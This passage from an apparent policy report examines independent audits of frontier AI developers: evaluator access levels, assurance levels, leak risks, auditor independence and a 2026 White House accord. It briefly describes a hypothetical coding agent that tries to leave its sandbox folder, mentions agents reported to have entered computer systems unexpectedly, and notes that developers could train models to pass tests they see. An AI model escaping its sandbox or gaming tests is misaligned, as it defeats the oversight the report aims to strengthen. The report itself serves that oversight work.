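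Congress was considering the Chip Security Act for its annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three export-control bills to the package. The main one would stop NVIDIA from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act was not yet law, and anyone planning to rely on it would need to check whether the final defence bill includes it.

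Even if it does, the act concerns where exported chips are, not what they compute, so an auditor who wants attestations or network recorders in an American laboratory will have to get them through a contract.

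## Letting outside auditors in, and limiting what they can take out

A contract can also give auditors direct access to a developer's systems. They can then question a model themselves, keep their own record of its answers, and choose which stored transcripts to read instead of accepting the ones the developer's staff send.

The invented coding agent tried to leave its folder in 30 of 1,000 test runs. Staff could make the claim of "fewer than 1%" look true by sending the auditor only completed runs. If the auditor instead drew 300 runs at random from the full list, they would expect about nine attempts. The chance of drawing two or fewer, few enough to support the claim, is only about 0.2%. Random sampling can't find attempts that the harness never logged, so the auditor has to run the agent again and record what it does.

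### Three levels of access to a model

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means in practice. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access, which they believe match the code's terms: "best practice" (AL1), "the state of the art" (AL2) and "more innovative" methods (AL3).

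| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Records the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts, read answers and written reasoning, switch off safety filters, and try versions without safety training | The system prompt, the topics in the training data, how well the safety filters work, and assertions about internal tests | Test logs, transcripts, training data and the model's files |
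| AL2 (grey-box) | Also retrain the model on their own data, change how it picks words, and see the probability of each word | Also how the model's tools are set up, and how staff ran the internal tests | The same, so evaluators know the method of each test but not what happened in each run |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also read and change the model's internal calculations | Also full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | The original transcripts, and all logs of everyday use |

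AL1 and AL2 both allow at least 20 business days, the code's minimum for most tests, and AL3 allows more. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, which is less time than even the lowest level requires. A drawback of longer tests is that the developer may change the model before release, so evaluators should record the hash of the version they tested.

Someone auditing logs gains little from AL1 or AL2. At AL1, the developer may simply assert that its internal tests found nothing different, as OpenAI once did when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, and none of the three includes logs of how customers or staff use a model. An evaluator with AL3 could study a model's internal calculations but could not check whether engineers had used the model before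 a research leader signed off on its safety tests.

The labels are not yet standard either. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the three labels used by Charnock and colleagues but puts raw reasoning and system prompts at AL2 instead of AL1. A contract should therefore list the items the auditor will get as well as the level.

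### Four levels of confidence in an audit

Brundage and colleagues grade whole audits instead of access to one model. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company. Their cost estimates are loose.

| Level | Length and cost | Main evidence | Records the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The auditor's own tests of one system, and the company's written statements | Nearly all, including test logs, incident records and anything about other models |
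| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats of some internal tests, samples of training and test logs, records of computing power, and staff interviews | Everything outside the samples |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision the auditor asks to see, plus continuous monitoring | The machines that produce the monitoring data |
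| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | The stored logs, though the auditor should be able to detect tampering |

At AAL-1, auditors can find glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but they take most of what the company tells them at face value. At AAL-2, they can find carelessness and cherry-picked test results, but they have to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical. They can't expect to detect most deliberate concealment until AAL-3, and even then someone who had compromised the monitoring system could deceive them.

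Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

The samples at AAL-2 are useful only if the auditor draws them, not the developer's staff.

For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read their internal models' raw reasoning but limited what it could publish. Each company could redact non-public details about itself, and could have withdrawn without the public knowing until it approved the remaining text. An auditor could prevent secret withdrawals by publishing the list of participants at the start.

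### What could leak, and from where

Hurel and colleagues work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, some from AI developers, and rated how much each kind of access would help someone cause each kind of harm. "High" means the harm would be much harder to cause without that access. A dash means they gave no rating.

| What the auditor can reach | Theft of the model | Copying of methods | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen login details |
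|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | Low | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

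Hurel and colleagues count test data and results among the kinds of access with the lowest overall risk, so developers have a weak case for refusing to share test logs on the grounds that someone might steal the model. They have a better case for withholding the model's own files, the weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without any of its safeguards.

The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The researchers call the ratings indicative and want to revise them as evidence from real evaluations comes in. Google supported the project and, like any developer, has an interest in how much access auditors get.

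None of their examples involves an auditor stealing a model. The closest is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the model's weights appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta had sent out copies of the files, which auditors rarely need because they can do most tests by sending prompts to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

Trade secrets can leak in less obvious ways. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can sometimes work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it gives to words. An auditor with several clients may also unintentionally carry know-how from one client to another.

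RUSI's table has no row for users' conversations, a serious omission for an audit of deployed models, but one of its examples shows the danger of giving a trusted outside party access to data. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases on Salesforce. The attackers used the tokens to copy large volumes of customer data. They didn't need to break into Salesforce itself because Drift already had access.

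The auditor METR had access to internal models at four rival companies for one report, and Brundage and colleagues put its staff at roughly 21 to 50 people. A government that wanted secrets from all four companies might find METR an easier target than any of them.

### What each control costs the auditor

Most of the remedies come from cybersecurity and older kinds of audit. Each protects the developer but slows the auditor down or lets the developer influence the audit.

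| Control | Cost in speed | Cost in independence |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the developer's premises | Travel, and only as many days as the developer will host | Staff can see who the auditor talks to and what they look at |
| Staged permissions: accounts that open only what the task needs and then expire | A wait for each new request | Each request shows the developer where the inquiry is heading |
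| Queries in a secure room or enclave | Slower computation, and some tools need every party online at once | The auditor may see only totals, not transcripts |
| Supervised export: staff check every file before it leaves | A review of each table and quotation | The developer can block evidence |
| Splitting secrets among several auditors | Time to coordinate | Nobody sees the whole picture |

When a developer grants access in stages, waiting for permission can take up all the time set aside for an audit. If an auditor needs ten follow-up permissions, one after another, and each takes two working days, the auditor waits 20 working days. A contract can set a deadline for each answer and let the auditor report any deadline the developer misses.

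Enclaves suit a single test better than an open-ended investigation. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system in which neither side sees the other's secrets, but only on small models that Anthropic doesn't sell.

Supervised export probably affects the findings most. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI kept most of the excerpts from agents' reasoning out of the public report. A developer has good reason to withhold passwords and customers' names, but a neutral reviewer could decide what to withhold in the developer's place. The auditor could then publish the number of refusals and the reason for each.

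Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing auditors' sessions. This helps catch anyone stealing information, but it can also show the developer which questions the auditor asks. Brundage and colleagues say the developer should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then train its models to pass them. An outside party could keep the session logs and open them only if someone suspects a leak.

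The other safeguard is a contract clause that makes auditors destroy the developer's data. This limits what someone could later steal from them, but Brundage and colleagues want a second auditor to be able to check the work. The two sides could leave a sealed copy of the evidence on the developer's premises and give the auditor its hash. If someone later disputes the finding, the second auditor can open the copy and use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed it.

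If a developer refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as existing auditing standards allow. This is harsher than Zhao's "undecidable" and gives the developer a reason to cooperate. The auditor would first have to let an arbitrator decide whether the reason was good.

### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still soften a report in the hope of being hired again. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between an auditing firm and a company it audits. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company.

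Other professions also limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. AI auditors would struggle to comply. A firm whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to keep each below 15% of its income, and there are not many frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting a higher limit or having firms also take on other kinds of client.

Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources of payment, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry. Insurers have a reason to want accurate reports, since they pay when something goes wrong. The paper doesn't recommend one payment model, because few studies have tested the alternatives.

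The best-known test comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some readings.

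Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new one, they falsely reported compliance far less often, and the plants polluted less. The second result matters more for the public, because it suggests that plants cleaned up once they could no longer count on a favourable report. The researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together, so the experiment doesn't show what any one change would achieve alone.

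### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

AI audits have the same conflict of interest as emissions audits, but they are harder to recheck. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare them with a fixed legal limit. It can also repeat an AI test if it has the same model, but can't easily recheck a judgement such as "the company's safeguards are adequate".

There are also far fewer AI developers to audit than there were plants in Gujarat. With many plants and auditors, a regulator there could assign auditors at random and notice one whose readings were always low. With six developers each audited twice a year, a body that rechecked a fifth of the audits would recheck only two or three a year. An auditor who falsified one report would have an 80% chance of going undetected.

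Rechecking a fifth of the findings in every audit would be better than rechecking every finding in a fifth of the audits. It takes about the same amount of work, and no auditor can count on being left out. Suppose a report contains 50 findings that someone can test again, and five are false. A checker who picks ten at random has a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five.

Random assignment needs adjusting too, because an expert in biological weapons can't replace an expert in computer security. A central body could draw at random from a list of qualified firms for each subject. The developer could object to a firm with a real conflict of interest but could not choose its replacement.

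### The White House accord

The US government's current plan leaves each company to hire its own auditor. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

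The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

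According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

These commitments leave most of the important terms to the companies. They set no minimum level of access, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor who only reads its documents. They also don't require anyone to publish the auditor's report or show it to the government. Stan points out that they set no date by which the auditors must finish. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the board committee's target date, which may be enough for AAL-1 but not for AAL-2.

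The government also cannot force a company to comply. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a news report that calls the accord "nonbinding", and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it carries no penalties for missing a deadline. The companies have still made a public promise, and each could make it more useful by disclosing its auditor's name, fee, level of access and right to publish.

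### The government's own testers

A government laboratory seems like a natural alternative to a hired auditor because it doesn't need a developer's money. The US has one in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which appears to be the same body under an earlier name, tested models before release through voluntary agreements with developers.

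CAISSI's independence is now in question. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that a White House office had recently begun informally supervising the centre's officials, who were asked to report to it. The White House also negotiated the accord with the companies that CAISSI tests, and would look bad if one of their models failed. The report doesn't show that anyone changed a test result. A fixed budget and a legal duty to publish results without outside approval would better protect a testing centre's independence.

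### Who would check the auditors

In December 2025, METR and seven other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. Auditors can adopt such a standard quickly, but the forum's members are setting rules for their own work.

Hurel and colleagues propose that developers, evaluators and policymakers agree on common terms, security practices and a way to exchange information about incidents. This would make access easier to negotiate. The plan is mainly for protecting developers' secrets, though, and it includes no body that could punish an auditor for a careless or dishonest report.

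Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw the credentials of firms that did bad work. A government would approve its standards, but the non-profit could pay more than a government agency and so compete for experts. To stop any one government or industry from controlling it, several governments would appoint board members, and many of them would come from outside both AI and auditing.

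This is the strongest of the three plans, because only this body could recheck an audit and penalise the auditor. Some of the plan's proponents work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would probably do the audits, though the body would also police them. The plan would need new laws, which could take years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, insurers and charities pay for independent reviews of audit quality and publish the results.

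### Cost, scarce experts and security

Price is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would equal just over 1% of the $86 million in chip time for the hypothetical training run. A small company could find even AAL-1 expensive, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some startups might decide not to launch a product. That is a reason to require less of small companies whose models pose little risk.

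The shortage of experts is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier models. Many other experts own shares in the companies. If a law required deep audits of every developer next year, many of those audits would probably be shallow. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics to do some of the work, and letting recent employees of AI companies take on narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no such ties.

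Auditors may also turn down the riskiest clients, because a lawsuit could cost far more than the fee. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. The protection would be narrow enough that a victim of a faulty AI system could still hold someone responsible.

The security objection becomes stronger as oversight grows, because a body that held unredacted reports on every developer would be one of the industry's most valuable targets for attackers. It could reduce that risk by sending inspectors to read the evidence on the developers' premises and keeping only the inspectors' conclusions and the hashes of the files they read.
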